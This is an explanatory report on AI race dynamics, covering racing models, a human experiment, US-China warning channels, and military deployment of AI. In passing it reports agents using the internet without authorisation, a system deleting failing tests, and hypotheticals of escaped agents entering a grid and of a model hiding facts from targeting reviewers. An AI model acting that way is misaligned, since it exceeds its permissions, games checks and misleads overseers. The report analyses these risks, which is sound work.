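When the danger is below the lower cutoff, firms that start level at the safe limit cannot keep to the safe pace for good, because either would gain by racing. Above the upper cutoff, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. Between the cutoffs, either can happen, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader's total return is 0.340 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start, so racing is slightly better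 for it.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. But developers often use a new model internally for some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it releases it, which is when the rival first sees it. When the danger lies between the cutoffs, firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

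In the example above, secrecy makes cheating more profitable than keeping to the safe limit, if we hold the danger constant at 0.9 whenever a firm exceeds that limit. A firm that keeps to the safe pace alongside its rival earns 0.40 times its initial rate of profit. If it exceeds the limit, it earns 0.34 times that rate when the rival responds at once, and 0.42 times when the rival never finds out.

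Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowledge increases danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy does. The results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong's older model choose their safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so they can learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so each can respond to the other's moves, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Real developers also adjust as they go, which makes the newer model the better guide on this point.

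The model is also optimistic in assuming that both firms know how great the danger is. A real firm that wrongly thinks the danger is low may race even when an accurate estimate would have persuaded it to slow down. The firms in the model also ignore harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of that harm into account.

### Why safer technology may not lower risk

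Developers may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, so better safety research may not solve the problem of racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this with two states that compete to use a new technology and learn more about it over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

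Suppose a powerful military AI system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 5% chance. A cautious state uses the weaker one. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 10%, and the state decides this is acceptable and switches to it. The powerful system has become safer, but the risk people face has doubled from 5% to 10%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful system's risk to 3%, the state would still have switched, and the risk people face would have fallen. These invented figures illustrate what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation, which is similar to drivers going faster because their brakes have improved.

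Bitter enemies are less prone to this because they may already be using the most dangerous version. If they are, they cannot switch to a more dangerous one, so an improvement only reduces the danger. Even so, enmity in the model either has no effect on the risk of disaster or increases it.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar feature. If being a given distance ahead of safety knowledge becomes less dangerous, firms have less reason to hold back and may start to race. Faster progress in safety knowledge gives them more reason to hold back, because firms that keep pace with it then give up less growth. The kind of safety research therefore matters. A method that makes a recklessly built system somewhat less likely to fail could encourage recklessness, whereas a tool that helps people notice and shut down a misaligned system protects them most if developers do not respond to it by taking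 bigger risks.

### An experiment with human players

The conclusions of formal models depend partly on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

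In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

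Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, and for a player who always chose Unsafe it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

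Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis, since players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups and their choices between gambles did not predict unsafe play. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

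The clearest other pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In the main statistical model, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. However, some pairs may be more reckless than others throughout a game, which would make each player seem to copy the other. In a second model that allowed for this, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

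The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safely, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them.

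A game like this tells us only a little about real AI development. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play the rivalry caused. Some people may have chosen Unsafe just because it paid more in each round. The setback affected only the player who suffered it, whereas a misaligned AI system could harm rivals and bystanders. A manager at an AI developer also answers to colleagues, lawyers and regulators, and has months to decide instead of two minutes. The experiment still shows that many people in a race will take a large risk with their own winnings, even when mutual caution would pay both sides much better. If developers also tend to follow each other, one careless firm could lower standards at firms that would prefer to be careful.

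### Whether a lead buys safety

One argument for the careful side getting as far ahead as possible is that a firm or country with a two-year lead can spend one of those years on safety. The older model partly supports this. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity, so a large enough lead makes the winner completely safe.

In the model, leads large enough for the leader to take every precaution are uncommon. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the lead must be at least half the range of capability, which happens in a quarter of races between two teams and about 3% of races between five. With an enmity of 1, the lead is practically never large enough.

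The state that is behind also chooses how much risk to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a wide gap is safer than a close race if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the weaker one has little hope of winning. But if they are highly hostile and the weaker state is fairly capable, it will gamble on a dangerous version of the technology, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners who are level may not want to risk cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then take more risks too, to make sure of finishing first.

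The safety gained from a lead also extends only to the leader's own systems. If the runner-up's system becomes misaligned, the leader's precautions won't keep it under control, although the leader may be able to help contain the damage. And the leader has to be willing to use up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader only slightly beyond the safe limit may pause while its rival catches up, but one far beyond it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety knowledge.

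A lead can help safety when it is wide and secure and the leader is willing to give it up. Trying to gain such a lead doesn't bring the same benefit, because both sides are still racing while they try to get far ahead.

### Whether the race is real

A more basic objection is that the United States and China have no AI race to win. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI has no finish line like the first Moon landing. They expect each side to keep acquiring new capabilities, with neither able to turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory without conquering or crippling the other.

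They also argue that knowledge of AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of another company's model. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic, another American developer, traced more than 16 million such exchanges with its models to three Chinese firms using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On this view, a country that speeds up its own AI development also speeds up its rival's.

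Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also consider AI systems that improve themselves, which might let a small lead grow faster than anyone could copy it, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Gan's scenario instead assumes that by the end of the period AI makes research ten times as fast with the same computing power. The value of being first depends heavily on who is right, which nobody has settled.

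If Arbel and Tokson are right, the pressure in the formal models should weaken, because it comes from the value of winning. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace a common rule would have set. Leaks also weaken the pressure, but they take time, and a four-month lead may still be worth a lot to a company.

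A race can reduce spending on safety even if no one can win it, as long as the people in charge believe a rival might get there first. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes China might get there first will accept less testing, even if China is not racing. China may then treat the American effort as a threat and speed up its own, which would make the belief partly true. RAND, a policy research organisation, has modelled a race to AGI between states and expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

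Arbel and Tokson's greatest concern about the idea of a race is that it damages safety, and they want governments to abandon the idea for that reason. They therefore challenge the case for racing but not the link between racing and accidents.

The project to build the first atomic bomb shows how long a belief in a race can last. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues write that fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead. Emery and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

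## How war and rivalry cut off shared warning

A misaligned system can cross a border through the internet in seconds, so the people who first notice it may be in a different country from the people who can shut it down. The two American companies involved in the Hugging Face intrusion traced it within a day of comparing records. Governments that are at war, or expect to be, have reasons not to compare records.

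### How warnings fail between enemies

Governments hide their failures from their enemies. If a country's military AI system goes wrong, admitting it would reveal a weakness and perhaps the system's existence. This secrecy mainly breaks the third link, passing on the warning. It can also make a failure harder to notice and trace at home, because officials who want to keep something from an enemy usually have to keep it from most of their own engineers and journalists too.

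A warning that does arrive may not persuade anyone, because enemies also send false ones. Suppose a foreign government tells American officials that an American AI system has escaped, and the officials had thought there was a 10% chance of this. The foreign government would send the warning in 90% of cases where it was true, and with probability f if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the warning is true is

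(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

An ally has little reason to lie, so f, the chance that it sends a warning when there is no danger, might be 1%. Its warning is then about 91% likely to be true. An enemy might want to trick the United States into switching off something useful. If its f is 30%, its warning is only 25% likely to be true, even though it is as likely as the ally to warn of a real danger. A 25% chance is still a good reason to check the logs. Disbelief therefore does the most harm to the fourth link, the decision to stop, when checking is slow or when the country needs the system for the war.

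Hostility between Russia and the West may have led Russia to discount a warning of a terrorist attack in 2024. On 7 March, the American embassy in Moscow warned publicly that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city. On 19 March, President Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western statements as blackmail meant to destabilise Russia. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside Moscow. Russian officials said afterwards that they had acted on the information but that it was too general, so disbelief may not fully explain why the attack succeeded. In 2017, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin had thanked Donald Trump for American intelligence that helped to stop a planned attack in St Petersburg.

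People may also mistake a runaway system for an enemy attack, which makes them more likely to retaliate than to work together to shut it down. 80,000 Hours notes that accidents and false alarms happened regularly during the Cold War, and that leaders were more likely to see them as hostile when tension was high. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He turned back before they met, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked President Kennedy in a letter, "What is this, a provocation?"

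Finally, war takes up people's attention. Security staff busy defending networks against the enemy may not notice that one strange intrusion among hundreds came from a misaligned system. Ministers running an offensive may put off deciding what to do about a system that has not yet killed anyone. Distraction mostly affects noticing and deciding, but it can also delay the shutdown if the engineers who know the system are working on something else.

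### Influenza, anthrax and a false alarm

During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the countries fighting the First World War censored their newspapers to protect morale. Newspapers in neutral Spain reported the disease freely, including the king's illness, so people elsewhere called it the Spanish flu, although few researchers think it began there. In the United States, many officials played down the danger. Philadelphia's health director allowed a parade to sell war bonds on 28 September, after the disease had reached the city, and some 200,000 people came. Within days the hospitals were full, and about 12,000 residents died over the following weeks.

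This is evidence that secrecy and distraction can delay a response to a danger that doctors already know about. But censorship explains only part of the death toll. Troopships and crowded army camps spread the virus, there was no vaccine, and many doctors were away with the armies. Spain also suffered badly, even though its newspapers reported the outbreak openly.

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a clearer case of secrecy, and it happened in peacetime. On 2 April 1979, spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city, now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. An honest account would have revealed a weapons programme that violated a treaty the Soviet Union had joined. Officials instead blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The city's doctors had to identify anthrax themselves by examining the bodies. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged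 in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994, American and Russian scientists showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

In 1983, a Soviet machine's mistake looked like an enemy attack. On 26 September, a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, nevertheless reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had detected no missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

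The warning was correctly attributed to a fault rather than an attack in this case, but that depended heavily on one man's judgement. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, since his superiors would have made their own checks. The Soviet government also kept the incident secret for years, so American officers could not use it to look for similar faults in their own systems.

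### Warnings that got through

Rivals have sometimes shared warnings even when relations were bad. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox, and it later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967. The campaign relied on governments to report outbreaks so that health workers could vaccinate everyone near each case. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

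Although the Soviet Union had done a great deal to eradicate smallpox, it did not report every outbreak. In 1971, smallpox infected ten people and killed three in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea. The government did not tell the World Health Organization about the outbreak, which could have exposed its secret programme to develop smallpox as a weapon. A former Soviet general later blamed a weapons test, though researchers disagree about the cause.

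During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate, so in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the aircraft were joining the war. Soviet crews in the area could see whether the aircraft did what he had said.

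The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. It banned mock attacks, gave captains signals for announcing their manoeuvres and had the two navies meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became less frequent, and the navies kept meeting through the tense early 1980s.

Rivalry was intense in all these cases, so it cannot by itself explain why some warnings got through and others did not. The most important difference is how much a government stood to lose by being honest. A report of natural smallpox or a rescue flight gave away no secret, whereas an honest account of Sverdlovsk would have exposed an illegal weapons programme. Warnings were also more likely to get through when the other side could check them by looking, and when both sides had agreed on a procedure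 before the emergency.

A country or company would lose relatively little by reporting the escape of an AI system that the public already uses. A failure in a secret military system, or in a company's best unreleased model, would be much more like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet Union covered up. The successful cases of shared warning also come from decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly, so they may be a poor guide to what enemies would share in an open war.

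### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Suppose that American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan while an American company tests whether its agents can find weaknesses in power-grid control software. Some of the agents get onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in July, and enter the real grid control system of a Chinese coastal province, though nobody in the company or the American government wanted them to.

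Chinese engineers notice the intrusion first. The agents' behavior doesn't much help them tell an accident from an attack, because agents sent by the American military would also try to gain control of the grid. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't change the odds. In a quiet year, the engineers might have thought the two equally likely before examining the intrusion. During a naval standoff, they might have thought an attack nine times as likely as an accident, and they would still think so afterward.

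The evidence that could change their minds is in the United States, where the company has a record of the task it gave the agents and perhaps of their written reasoning. If the company promptly tells the American government, the government could give China these records. But they would show China what the best American agents can do and which software flaws those agents know about, and American spies may be using some of the same flaws. The government might prefer to have the company shut the agents down quietly and hope that the grid keeps working.

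If the American government admits what happened, Chinese officials will realize that a real attacker would also call it an accident. An offer to stop the agents within the hour would help but would not prove innocence, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it off. A list of every machine the agents entered, every password they took and every flaw they used would be more convincing, since an attacker would not want to reveal these. The list would also let Chinese engineers lock the agents out without first deciding whether to believe the explanation.

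Without such help, China might disconnect the grid's control computers from outside networks, which would protect only the province. China might also respond to the accident by retaliating against American networks and cutting the connections that the company needs to reach its agents.

Researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as writing that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

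### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have started to set up a channel for such incidents. Their 2026 talks focused at first on misuse. At a summit in Beijing in May, delegations discussed best practices for keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

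During trade talks in the United States in September, the American and Chinese governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Around the same time, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) list mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

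Later that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to continue the dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

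The governments have announced plans on testing but no common rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin column on what the dialogue should cover next, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

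The plan for notification is also vague. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not published a definition of "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

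The channel's usefulness will depend on how an incident is defined. If an incident must already have harmed the other country, China would hear about the escaped agents in the thought experiment only once they were inside its grid. If any loss of control counts, both governments would have to report failures in secret programmes, and the history of Sverdlovsk suggests they would not.

The agreement also has no means of enforcement or verification, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. She treats the channel and dialogue as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to improve communication and transparency between rivals, not arms control. Such measures can work, and the 1963 hotline did not include inspections either. But Soviet sailors could watch American aircraft, whereas Chinese officials have no comparable way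 to watch AI agents inside an American data centre. They could not tell whether a warning was accurate or how many incidents the United States had not disclosed.

Another weakness is that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and by late November China was warning the United States against new tariffs, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs* (2026). In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan, according to 80,000 Hours. A government could likewise suspend AI warnings over a dispute about something else, probably when they were most needed.

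Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left large disputes over AI chips unresolved. Xi called for cooperation on AI, and Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The next AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. There seems to be no public account of its results.

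DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where leading Chinese specialists opposed calls to slow AI development but supported cooperation with the United States on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. If reports were compulsory and routine, a single report would be less embarrassing, though governments would still be tempted to exempt their armed forces.

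The two militaries hold separate talks that more closely resemble the 1972 agreement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that in November they reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and a working group on crisis communication met in Washington. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the thought experiment, the officers watching the warships would probably not be the officials receiving the AI alert, so each government would also need to pass the warning quickly between its own departments.

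### Whether rivals detect more

Rivals watch each other closely, so hostility might improve the chance that somebody notices a misaligned system. A foreign intelligence service that has broken into an AI developer's network may see trouble that the developer's own government doesn't know about. The service might also embarrass its rival by publicising the failure, which would warn everyone else.

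Outsiders have exposed concealed accidents before. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. The Soviet government admitted it later that day. But Sweden was not an enemy and had no spies to protect, and the radiation was easy to measure. American intelligence suspected within a year that something had gone wrong at Sverdlovsk, but when the United States raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet government repeated its story about contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible for years. The suspicion came too late to help the victims and did not lead to a confession.

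Spying may help more with attribution. In the thought experiment, a Chinese spy in Washington might be able to report that nobody had ordered an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, did something similar in the early 1980s when he told the British that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. A government is also more likely to believe its own spy than an enemy's denial.

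An intelligence service that passes on a warning may reveal how it got the information. It may prefer to keep watching or to copy the model, and copying could leave a misaligned system running in two countries. The American warning to Russia in 2024 shows that services sometimes warn an enemy, but that the enemy may not listen. Surveillance also gives developers a reason to share information with fewer people, which can make problems harder for insiders to notice.

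The five-link calculation shows how these effects might combine. If each link has a 0.8 chance of holding, the whole chain holds 33% of the time. Suppose rivalry raises the chance that somebody notices to 0.96 but halves the chance that a warning gets through, to 0.4. The chain then holds only 20% of the time. Even perfect surveillance would not make up for a fall in the warning link from 0.8 to below 0.64. These numbers are made up, but detection can only improve so far, and in a war the loss of communication could easily outweigh the gain.

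### Estimates of the risk from great power war

Ord estimates that about a tenth of existential risk would disappear if great power war were impossible. This is a personal judgement, which he reached by imagining a century in which everyone knew the great powers would not fight and asking how much of the danger would remain. He did not calculate it from the frequency of past wars or from a model of how war affects AI.

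Stephen Clare, who wrote the guide for 80,000 Hours, relied more on history to estimate a one-in-three chance of such a war before 2050, and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. At the historical rate of two wars a century, the great powers had only a 20% chance of going 80 years without another one, as they have since 1945. Clare takes this as some evidence that nuclear weapons, trade or democracy have made such wars less likely. But an outcome with a 20% chance is not very surprising, and several close calls during the Cold War suggest that luck played a part. He therefore chose a lower figure than the historical rate implies, also drawing on forecasts and statistical models.

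Clare's separate estimate of existential risk covers only catastrophes that war causes directly, so it leaves out any effect on shared warning. He also considered how tension without war affects other dangers, but was too uncertain to give a number. Tension makes cooperation harder, but it may also speed up defensive technology. Countries that distrust each other may also adopt different policies, which would make them less likely to all make the same mistake.

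His one-in-three figure can still illustrate how much war might add to accident risk through lost warnings. Suppose, as in the calculation above, that a dangerous misaligned system has a 10% chance of arising and that war lowers the chance of stopping it from 33% to 20%. Accident risk is then 6.7% in peacetime and 8% in wartime, so a one-in-three chance of war raises the overall risk by about 0.4 percentage points. The inputs are invented, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. The calculation also leaves out the damage rivalry can do without a war, as it did at Sverdlovsk.

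## Military pressure to deploy autonomous systems

If armed forces hurry to get new weapons before their enemies do, they may field an AI system before the people supervising it have learned how it fails.

### Which decisions the machine makes

An attack involves several decisions, including which target to strike, when to fire and when to break off. A system is autonomous in one of these decisions if no person has to make or approve it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator is watching and could override.

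A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen. An advisory system only gives advice, for example by ranking possible targets for an officer, who decides which to strike. These are American definitions, and other countries have not agreed on a definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls this lack of agreement a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons. If an officer approves every target on the list, an advisory system is in effect choosing the targets, even though the rules have not changed.

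A system can be highly autonomous and still pose little risk of misalignment. A small drone that recognises tanks and flies into them may hit a bus by mistake, but it can't plan ways to avoid correction. A general-purpose model that helps plan an air campaign only gives advice, but is much closer to the kind of system that could pursue a hidden goal. For accident risk, the most worrying military systems are general-purpose models that can also act, for example by running programs or sending instructions to other machines.

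### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot air and missile defence battery detected it, and the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft sent no signal to identify itself as friendly, probably because of a power fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

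British investigators found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

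The Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the batteries had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all their alarms. A crew that had practised mainly against incoming missiles would not have expected such a high proportion of false alarms.

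The Patriot was not misaligned, because it applied rules that engineers had written and had no goal learned in training. The three deaths were accidents in the ordinary sense, but they fall outside accident risk as defined earlier. They still show how little protection a human decision may give. The crew could have refused to fire on the Tornado, but almost everything they knew about it came from the system whose output they were supposed to check.

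General-purpose AI can have the same problem, and it also creates new ones. Investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and recommend narrower ones, whereas nobody can reliably read a language model's goals from its internal numbers. A misaligned model with access to military networks might also hide its mistakes and act on systems beyond its own equipment, neither of which a Patriot can do.

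### The "AI-first" memo

In a strategy memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" warfighting force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which could refer to agreement between government offices or to the goals of AI systems.

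Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when they buy AI. They must also report every month on how fast they are deploying it. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants to remove "blockers". These probably include tests that take too long as well as obstacles to testing, because the list ends with other policies that slow down fielding. He tells staff to approach questions of risk as if the country were at war.

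Thirty days is not necessarily reckless, because developers test their models before release. But they may not have tested them on secret intelligence, or alongside the weapons and software that the military will connect them to. Problems can also take longer than a month to understand. OpenAI took almost two months to contain its own agents after the first signs of their unauthorised internet use, even though they were running on its own computers.

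In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support removing many old barriers but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June repeated the one-month target and called for reliable, controllable AI, but assigned no office or money to ensure this. Orders to hurry do not always work, however, and Kane and Chaudhry note that the department missed its own July deadline for showing the first results of its priority AI projects.

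Hegseth has since applied the same approach to autonomous weapons. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the command, Vincent (2026) reported in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

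The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want competitions, exercises and combat to determine which systems the military buys in large numbers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". These are demanding tests of whether a weapon works, but they are less useful for checking whether a system has the right goal. A misaligned system can perform very well on whatever its users measure, as the software-repair system did when it deleted failing tests.

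### Human review in the Iran war

The United States used a language model to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that brings together intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. In the first 24 hours, Claude and Maven helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

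A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each one depends on how many people shared the work. Twenty people working around the clock could spend nearly half an hour on each target, while two would have less than three minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven that gives a figure of 5,000 targets in one day, which would leave the twenty people under six minutes for each. Officers may have studied some targets, such as air bases, for years before the war. Without knowing how many people checked the list and what they already knew, we can't tell whether the review was thorough.

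More time would not help much if reviewers trusted the system too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even with good reason to doubt it. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models may encourage this bias because they write well and give precise coordinates.

The bias can cancel out the benefit of a better model. In a hypothetical example, a model proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and wary officers catch 18 of the mistakes, so the military strikes two wrong targets. A newer model gets only five of 1,000 wrong, but the officers come to trust it, barely look at its proposals and catch only one mistake, so the military strikes four wrong targets. If the officers had stayed alert, the better model would have reduced the number of wrong strikes.

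Misalignment could make the reviewers' task even harder. If a developer rewards a model during training whenever officers approve its recommendations, the model may learn to aim for approval. It could then leave out facts that might make an officer hesitate, such as a school next to a military building. These omissions would be harder to spot than random mistakes, because the model would have learned to write recommendations that get past careful readers. There is no public evidence that Claude or any other model did this in the Iran war.

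Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He acknowledged that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

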